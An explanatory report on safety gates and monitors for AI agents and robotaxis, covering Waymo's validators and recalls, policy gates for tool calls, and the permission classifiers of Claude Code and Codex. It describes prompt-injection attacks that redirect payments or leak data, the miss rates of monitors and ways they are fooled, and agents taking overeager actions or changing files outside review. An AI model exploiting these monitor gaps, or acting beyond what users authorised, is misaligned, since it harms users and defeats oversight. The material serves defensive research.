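Both NVIDIA and Waymo describe a separate safety component alongside their driving models. NVIDIA sells a platform called Halos OS to companies that build robotaxis. Its safety layer has deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings, that should stay within defined bounds. Carmakers can combine it with end-to-end models, including NVIDIA's own Alpamayo family.

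Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses more machine learning in its check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a separate onboard AI system examines every path the driving model proposes and stops those that break a limit or risk a collision. The limits come from physics and traffic law, which people can write down, but the system applies them using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo does not specify which decisions come from fixed code and which from a trained model, so the system may well contain both hand-written and learned constraints.

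Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a driving model that makes such a check possible by outputting explicit objects and a map of the road, in addition to internal signals that only other parts of the network can use. A validator can compare a planned path with the objects and the map. The guard on TransFuser relies on similar outputs. In Waymo's design, the underlying model also supplies signals for validating paths, so the validation layer, though separate from the driving model, may share some of its mistakes about the scene.

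Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. The Axios article, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, notes that this argument also helps Waymo commercially, because competitors such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely on end-to-end networks and Waymo's lead rests on years of testing.

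Neither company's account includes the full list of rules, the values of parameters such as the assumed braking rate, or how often the safety layer overrides the driving model. Both also omit the miss rate, the false-block rate, and any comparison of the same car with and without the layer. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but this figure is for the whole system, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the checks contribute.

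### When one rule overrides another

Waymo's December 2025 software recall shows how a car can break a simple traffic rule because another requirement takes priority. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

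Waymo's cars also had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive past it to clear the road, a problem the features had not caused before. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. In November 2025, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

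Each requirement was reasonable, but Waymo had not ranked them correctly for situations where both applied, and a change elsewhere in the software exposed the problem. Testing either requirement alone could have missed it. Waymo's filing doesn't state whether the features were written code or learned behaviour, and it doesn't mention the validation layer, so the case is not evidence about how well that layer works.

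The update did not end the incidents. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The regulator has not yet determined their causes, which may differ from the original one. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, a preliminary report by US accident investigators (NTSB, 2026).

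Priorities were also part of the problem in another recall, after Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. While engineers worked on the software, Waymo used a much simpler written limit on where its cars could drive on freeways.

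## How well do written policy gates work on agents that call tools?

The guard on TransFuser could act only on hazards the car had detected. An agent that handles bookings, refunds or payments works mostly with database records, so a policy gate can look up many of the facts it needs. Without a gate, the agent typically gets the company's policy in its prompt and must apply it correctly before every call.

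τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark, simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the benchmark scores the final state of the database. Some of its tools don't enforce the policy, so the airline's cancellation tool will cancel a booking that the policy protects. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a small older model, GPT-4o mini, on the airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

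They then wrote four short checks that read the database before each change. The model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that they did not repeat. Blocking a forbidden call can raise the success rate because a wrongly cancelled booking already counts as a failure, while a blocked call gives the agent another chance.

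The four checks varied a lot in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage check blocked 42, but the benchmark's reference solution also makes 40 of those calls. Similar checks brought no gain at the shop, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. The program also let a call through if a check crashed, which a company might not want for payments.

### One refund, step by step

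LEANGUARD, the gate that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean 4, instead denies a call if anything goes wrong during the check. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and have the refund sent to a different credit card from the one used to buy it. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The agent proposes the return anyway, with the order number, the item and the new card as arguments.

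Before the tool runs, a program called an adapter reads the relevant records from the database. The gate combines them with its own journal of earlier events. Nothing the agent has written counts as evidence, and neither does text in a tool's output, so a planted note saying that the customer has already approved a refund has no effect. The gate then evaluates the rules that apply to returns:

| Rule | Source of the evidence | Result |
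|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the return tool | Policy | Pass |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Journal and database | Pass |
| The agent looked up the order's status first | Journal | Pass |
| The shop has delivered the order | Database | Pass |
| The customer confirmed this exact return | Confirmation record | Pass |
| The money goes to a permitted payment method | Database | Fail |

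The failed rule alone blocks the refund, even though the customer agreed to it. The gate returns the rule's name and a hint. The agent can then propose a refund to the original card, but it has to ask the customer again first, because a confirmation works only once and only for the arguments the customer approved.

The gate also records the refund in its journal before sending it. If the payment system then times out, the agent can't retry and pay the customer twice.

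### The admission formula and its proof

LEANGUARD has three kinds of rule. A permit $p$ marks a call as one the agent may make, a requirement $r$ adds a condition, and a prohibition $f$ rules a call out. With $c$ for the proposed call, the database facts and the journal, the decision is

$$\text{allow}(c)\iff\bigvee_{p}p(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r}r(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\;\wedge\;\text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

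LEANGUARD allows a tool call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every rule evaluates without an error. The last condition matters most for prohibitions. Suppose a company prohibits refunds to frozen accounts and an account's record is missing. A program that doesn't check for missing records might find no sign that the account is frozen and issue the refund. LEANGUARD treats the missing record as an error and denies the refund.

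Rules can also use three operators to check whether something held at the previous relevant event, happened at least once, or has held ever since some event. A rule can limit these checks to one order or one customer, so looking up one order's status doesn't permit a change to another order.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the evaluator allows a call only if the call satisfies the formula under a separate temporal-logic definition of the rules. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, not while the agent works. The proof rules out bugs in the evaluator, but not mistakes in translating the policy into rules. It assumes that the adapter reports the database correctly and that every important call goes through the gate. The proof also doesn't cover turning a conversation into a record of consent, which a language model did in the experiments.

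The policies for the three τ²-bench companies contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted them from the benchmark's policy texts, and people reviewed and corrected them. The policies cover only the parts of each text that a check on tool calls can enforce.

### LEANGUARD on ordinary customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With the gate they made none, which the design guarantees because only permitted calls run. The count of 33 leaves out changes the customer had not confirmed, because the team could not check consent in recordings.

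Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. When the gate refused calls without giving a reason, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. The loss came from the shop, where success fell by 7.9 percentage points even when the gate gave reasons. Success rose slightly at the airline and the phone company.

Agents often failed to recover from a policy denial. In 1,269 of the 1,613 denials, another step could have fixed the problem, such as logging the customer in or asking for approval. Yet agents met the missing requirement and completed the action for only 5.5% of actions denied without a reason and 9.1% of those denied with one. *LedgerAgent* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by giving the agent the facts before it decides. It reports that agents succeeded more consistently in four customer-service domains when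 observed facts were kept in a separate record, which was used both in the prompt and to check changes.

LEANGUARD's automatic repair might also help, but agents have not yet used it. On recorded calls, it found a permitted version of 88 of the 252 that had been denied because of a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. 64 of those repairs changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method, as in the lamp example.

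A language model that judged the episodes against the full policy text flagged violations in 9.7% of them without the gate and 6.5% with it. The gate had allowed every call in the 88 episodes that were still flagged. An audit found that the judge was sometimes wrong, for instance when it flagged 18 roaming activations that were correct because the customer was abroad. In other cases, the agent broke a part of the policy that the gate had no rule for, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. A few episodes had faulty confirmation records, including one type that lacked the customer's payment limit.

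### LEANGUARD under attack

DTap is a benchmark of attacks on agents in simulated applications. In a direct attack, the attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, and in an indirect one, the instructions are in content the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues wrote descriptions of what 199 tools do and allowed the agents only to read the customer's own records and public data. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

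| | Harmless tasks, no gate | Harmless tasks, gate | Direct attacks, no gate | Direct attacks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| All domains tested | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

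An agent without permission to book anything can't book a trip for the customer or an attacker, so the zeros for travel don't show that the gate can distinguish the two. The telecom result looks much better because the harmless tasks there rarely required changes. The medical agents could not register a patient, which made nearly every later step fail. Without the medical domain, the success rate on harmless tasks still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. A realistic deployment would permit some changes, so its protection could be weaker than these figures suggest.

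The gate also stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. Almost half were general shell commands, whose effects depend on arbitrary text. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, which don't state the price in advance. Denying such calls is safe but makes the tools useless to the agent.

*AgentTrust* checks shell commands by matching their text against 170 written rules. It first undoes common disguises, such as a variable that stands for the delete command. It reached the expected verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, though its author had patched the rules before that test. Rules are easier to write for a refund tool, because the amount, order and destination arrive as separate arguments.

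### Compiling a policy text into rules

Writing rules by hand takes engineers time, and they have to revise the rules whenever the policy changes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this work. Its compiler splits a policy into clauses and has a language model propose rules for each clause five times. Ordinary code then checks the proposals, keeps those that win a majority vote, and produces the final rules. The language model can choose only from a fixed list of human-written conditions, such as "the order is not pending", and the names of existing tools. The compiled gate makes decisions without a language model.

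Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. Under the shop's policy, agents must authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by looking them up by email, or by name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler keeps a list of the tools that can satisfy each condition, which it used to exempt those two from the rule.

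| Defect | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Rule reads an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and nobody can narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Defective proposals | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The compiler repaired or rejected all of these by comparing names in lists, without a theorem prover. After merging duplicates, it produced ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. When Yu and colleagues switched off every check for another set of proposals, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors, so a better model alone may not fix the problem.

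These checks test each rule separately, so two rules that both pass can still block each other. A rule can also function but misstate the instruction it came from. A phone company's instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on recordings of agents without a gate. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

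### How much the compiled rules helped

To measure violations, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand and applied it to recordings of the agent running with and without the gate. The agent was Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
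| Changes that broke a reference rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The violation rates without a gate are far higher than the 28 episodes in 1,390 that Sankar and colleagues found. One reason is that Yu and colleagues counted changes the customer had not confirmed, which were the most common violation in their tests. They also required a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent has announced, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

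At the airline, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate and completed more tasks, although the gain in completed tasks is statistically clear only for success in two, three or four repeated runs. At the shop, the agent was about as active and completed about as many tasks as it did without the gate. The compiled airline rules did at least as well as the 16 hand-written ones. A language-model verifier that read the whole conversation had similar task success but needed a model call for each decision and lengthened the simulations by 74%.

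Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of those clauses limits where refunds may go, so the NOMOS gate would have let through the lamp refund that LEANGUARD stops.

One NOMOS airline rule instead blocked too much. The policy says that passengers can't change basic economy flights but can upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. This can make a task impossible to complete, because passengers sometimes have to upgrade before they can change a flight. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a test in which a different gate correctly refused to change a basic economy flight that the agent should have upgraded first. The NOMOS rule would have blocked the upgrade too.

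### Checking where a payment's target came from

AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Ray also used, includes a simulated bank. The bank has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and compiled it into three rules. The most important rule blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's transaction history.

One rule in the gate, which checks the recipient of a transfer, covers seven of the benchmark's nine goals for attacks on the bank. These seven all need a transfer to the attacker's account, which the user never named. One orders the agent to transfer as much money as possible, another splits $30,000 into three payments, and a third hides the user's private data in the subject line of a zero-dollar payment. The rule ignores the attacker's wording, the amount and the subject line. The gate's other two rules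 cover attempts to change the user's password and to redirect a scheduled payment.

In 183 of 432 combinations of task and attack, the agent tried to carry out the attacker's call, and the gate refused every time. The attacks included an adaptive one whose text claimed that the user had approved the payment. Without the gate, the standard attack succeeded in 46.5% of cases. The test somewhat favoured the gate because its designers wrote the policy for a benchmark whose attacks they could read.

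The rule still lets an agent send money to the wrong person if that person is already a payee. In 15 of the 432 cases, an agent confused by the planted text paid someone in the transaction history, usually a friend of the user. In one such error, Llama 3.3 sent $40,000 to known payees when the user had only asked a question. An attacker might also get into the history by first sending the user a small payment, but the benchmark can't test this.

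### Rules from the request or from the policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and can revise them as the agent learns more. A revision needs approval if a solver finds that it would allow new calls, but takes effect automatically if it only removes permissions. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every revision was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

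Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version on the simulated bank, with Gemma 4 as both the agent and the writer of the rules:

| | No gate | Progent | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 46.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 64.9% | 52.1% | 67.4% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 79.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent happened in two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The user did not give the account number, so rules derived from the request could not specify the recipient, and Progent allowed payment to the attacker's account. The NOMOS rule comes from the bank's policy and applies however the user phrases the request. In one of those tasks, though, the real account number appeared only in the bill, so the NOMOS gate also refused the legitimate payment. With only 16 tasks, the difference between the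 two gates in the last row could be chance.

The same trade-off is much worse in other kinds of work. Yu and colleagues wrote policies for AgentDojo's three other settings and compared task success without attacks:

| | Attacks, no gate | Attacks, gate | Tasks, no gate | Tasks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
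| Team chat (Slack) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In banking, users mostly pay people they have named in the request or paid before. In team chat, a user might normally ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted. The agent then has to open a link the user never mentioned, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. A rule that checks only whether the user named the target can't distinguish the normal request from the attack, so it blocks both. The rule could be relaxed to trust more sources, but that might let some attacks through.

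CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks the origin of every value throughout a task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information such as an email address from untrusted text. The program labels each value with its source and who may read it, and written policies check those labels before each tool call. An instruction planted in the untrusted text can't add a step to the program, though it can still change a value.

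Small models struggle with this design. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested it in *CapLite* with 15 open models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but agents completed just 24.9% of tasks without attacks, compared with 59.4% when unprotected. With one model, the program failed to run in 68% of episodes. With Progent, agents completed 43.8% of tasks, but 676 attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduces task completion less for larger models. Yu and colleagues cite a drop from 84% to 77% in CaMeL's best-known test.

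Xu and colleagues also built a stricter gate, which allows a change only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and object the change affects. With this gate, no attack succeeded and agents completed 28.1% of tasks. Some tasks failed because the gate needed the user to confirm a value and the test had no user to answer. Most of the failures were related to the small models' planning, so a stronger model might do better with the same gate.

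### Harms with no tool call to block

All these gates act on tool calls, but an agent can also do harm through what it writes to the user. In DTap, 289 attacks still succeeded with LEANGUARD in place. The gate allowed no calls that changed anything in any of these attacks, and no calls at all in 158 of them. The agents misreported the amount of a bill, invented a company policy, asked for card details under a false pretext or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Sankar and colleagues looked separately at customer-service and travel attacks that needed only text. The success rate of these attacks fell from 41.0% to 30.2%, a much smaller drop than for attacks that needed tools.

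The travel results for NOMOS include the same kind of failure. Four of the five attacks that succeeded there only required the agent to recommend a particular hotel. In the fifth, the agent created a calendar event for the attacker because the compiled rule checked whether the user had asked for some change, not whether they had asked for that event.

A tool call can also follow every rule and still cause harm. In one test with Llama 3.3, the user asked the agent to send an email to a specific address, and a planted instruction made it include the user's passport and credit card numbers. The email complied with the written policy because the user had named the address. Blocking it would have required checking whether the user wanted those details in the message.

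## What happened when coding agents moved from allowlists to classifiers?

A policy gate on a refund tool can check the amount, order and destination. But coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the computer's command line, where one command can run any program. Early in 2026, Claude Code and Codex still let the agent do what written rules allowed and made it ask the user about the rest. During the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave most of those decisions to a language-model reviewer. Most of the published figures on how well this works come from the two companies, and independent tests have been less favourable.

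### Why prompts and allowlists wore out

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this difference is at best weak evidence that they had stopped reading the requests.

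The settings files are stronger evidence. A user tired of permission prompts can write an allow rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permits any command that starts with `python`. A Python script can delete files, read passwords or send data to a server, so the rule permits nearly everything. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% with rules for Python or similar programs, so nearly everyone who had written a rule had given up most of the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

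Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users similarly let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox.

The software applied all these rules correctly, but the allowlists failed because the people maintaining them kept widening them to avoid interruptions, which no proof about a rule checker can prevent.

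### How auto mode decides

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule that it recognises as permitting arbitrary code, such as the Python rule. Otherwise, the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier. The suspended rules return when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules is incomplete. Narrower rules still apply, and the actions they allow run immediately, as do read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts those edits because developers can inspect them through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

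Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs before limiting the classifier to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Leaving out tool outputs makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID by searching the cluster or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against prompt injection. By August, Anthropic had started giving the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved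 work.

Anthropic wrote most of the classifier's prompt as a fixed template, with instructions for working out what a command really does and whether the user has authorised it. Under the template, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Users can edit the lists of trusted systems, block rules and exceptions. The default block rules cover actions such as sending internal data outside, turning off logging and searching for passwords that the user didn't supply.

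The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model considers the same information again and reasons in writing before it gives a final answer. The second stage can therefore reverse a false block but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic published these results from its own tests:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
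|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees. The 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Because the set is so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then force-pushes, which can overwrite the history stored on the server. The classifier recognises that a force-push is dangerous but treats the request as permission for it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits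 outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic later instructed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule still depends on the classifier recognising when an action would leak code or secrets.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A false block therefore usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present.

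### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Anthropic describes a 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. In August 2026, it published a study of how carefully people review. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

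| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

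The study is good evidence that people stop reading repeated requests, but it probably exaggerates the difference in everyday use. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while most of the classifier's known misses involve doubt about whether the user had consented. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands each side refused, so there is no false-block rate to set beside the 89%.

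Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

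Anthropic then commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on the full set fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

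Trajectory Labs, another testing company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the classifier had very few attacks to stop. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes about the security of AI agents, asked for more independent confirmation of the result.

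Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Codex puts a sandbox first

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026, but kept a written limit in front of it. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands without network access. Only a request to go beyond those limits reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

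| | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Agent found a safer way after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The sandbox handled about 93% of the actions without a model judging them. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, so the miss rate can't be calculated from the snapshot.

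The reviewer is a second Codex agent whose only task is to decide whether the action should run. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts with read-only checks. OpenAI gives its reviewer much of the material that Anthropic withholds. This material should help the reviewer establish where a job number came from, but it also brings untrusted text into the review.

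Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous cases involving overeager actions, 99.3% of those involving prompt injections and 96.1% of those in a set of difficult monitoring cases. These are OpenAI's own figures, from existing and synthetic tests. The prompt injection figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

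OpenAI's 90.3% can't be compared directly with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI used synthetic ones. OpenAI measured false blocks against users' own decisions, and its reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. But if those users were approving by habit, some of the requests may have deserved a refusal.

Trajectory Labs also tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

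After a denial, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. OpenAI advises users to handle routine work with narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, because a broad rule for `python` can remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to enforce.

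The protection also depends on people leaving it on. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that this happened most often when users had enabled full access and were using neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. In those cases, the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

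Tests by or for both companies found that their reviewers can be misled into approving actions they should block. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such reviewers to provide firm guarantees. They also say Auto-review can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

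Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested how well auto mode judges whether a user's request covers a particular action, which is where most of its known misses occur. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake would cause. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, owner and environment determined which items the agent could touch, and there were always similar items nearby that it had to leave alone.

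The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | All actions | Actions the classifier reviewed | File edits it did not review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 142 | 91 | 51 |
| Let through | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) |
| Authorised actions | 111 | 69 | 42 |
| Blocked | 22 (19.8%) | 22 (31.9%) | 0 |

The last column follows from auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project folder, which don't go to the classifier. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel a job for ticket 4812, and the agent picks a job for ticket 4819. If it uses the cancel command, the classifier can block the mistake. But the benchmark kept its list of jobs in a file inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited that file instead. It did so because file editing was the tool it had, not to avoid review.

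The result is much worse than Anthropic's 17%, partly because of these file edits. In many real projects, editing a local file wouldn't cancel a running job, so the benchmark may overstate this gap. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap matters where project files control real systems, as in configuration management. Excluding the file edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones employees had noticed in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier also couldn't find out who owned a job, because Anthropic withholds the output of the agent's search from it. Ji and colleagues say their test used a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. Neither test measures how often real users make requests this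 ambiguous, so neither gives the miss rate a typical user should expect.

The extra caution had little benefit in this test. When a mistake would have affected shared or live systems, the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Nearly all of the gain came from service restarts.

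The test used one agent model, simulated tools and the April 2026 version of auto mode, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Another Claude model applied the fixed rule to decide whether each action was authorised. A person checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

### When the command hides its effect

A reviewer can also fail when the request is clear, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleaning steps a project's Makefile contains. The command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and a reviewer that receives only the command can't tell which will happen.

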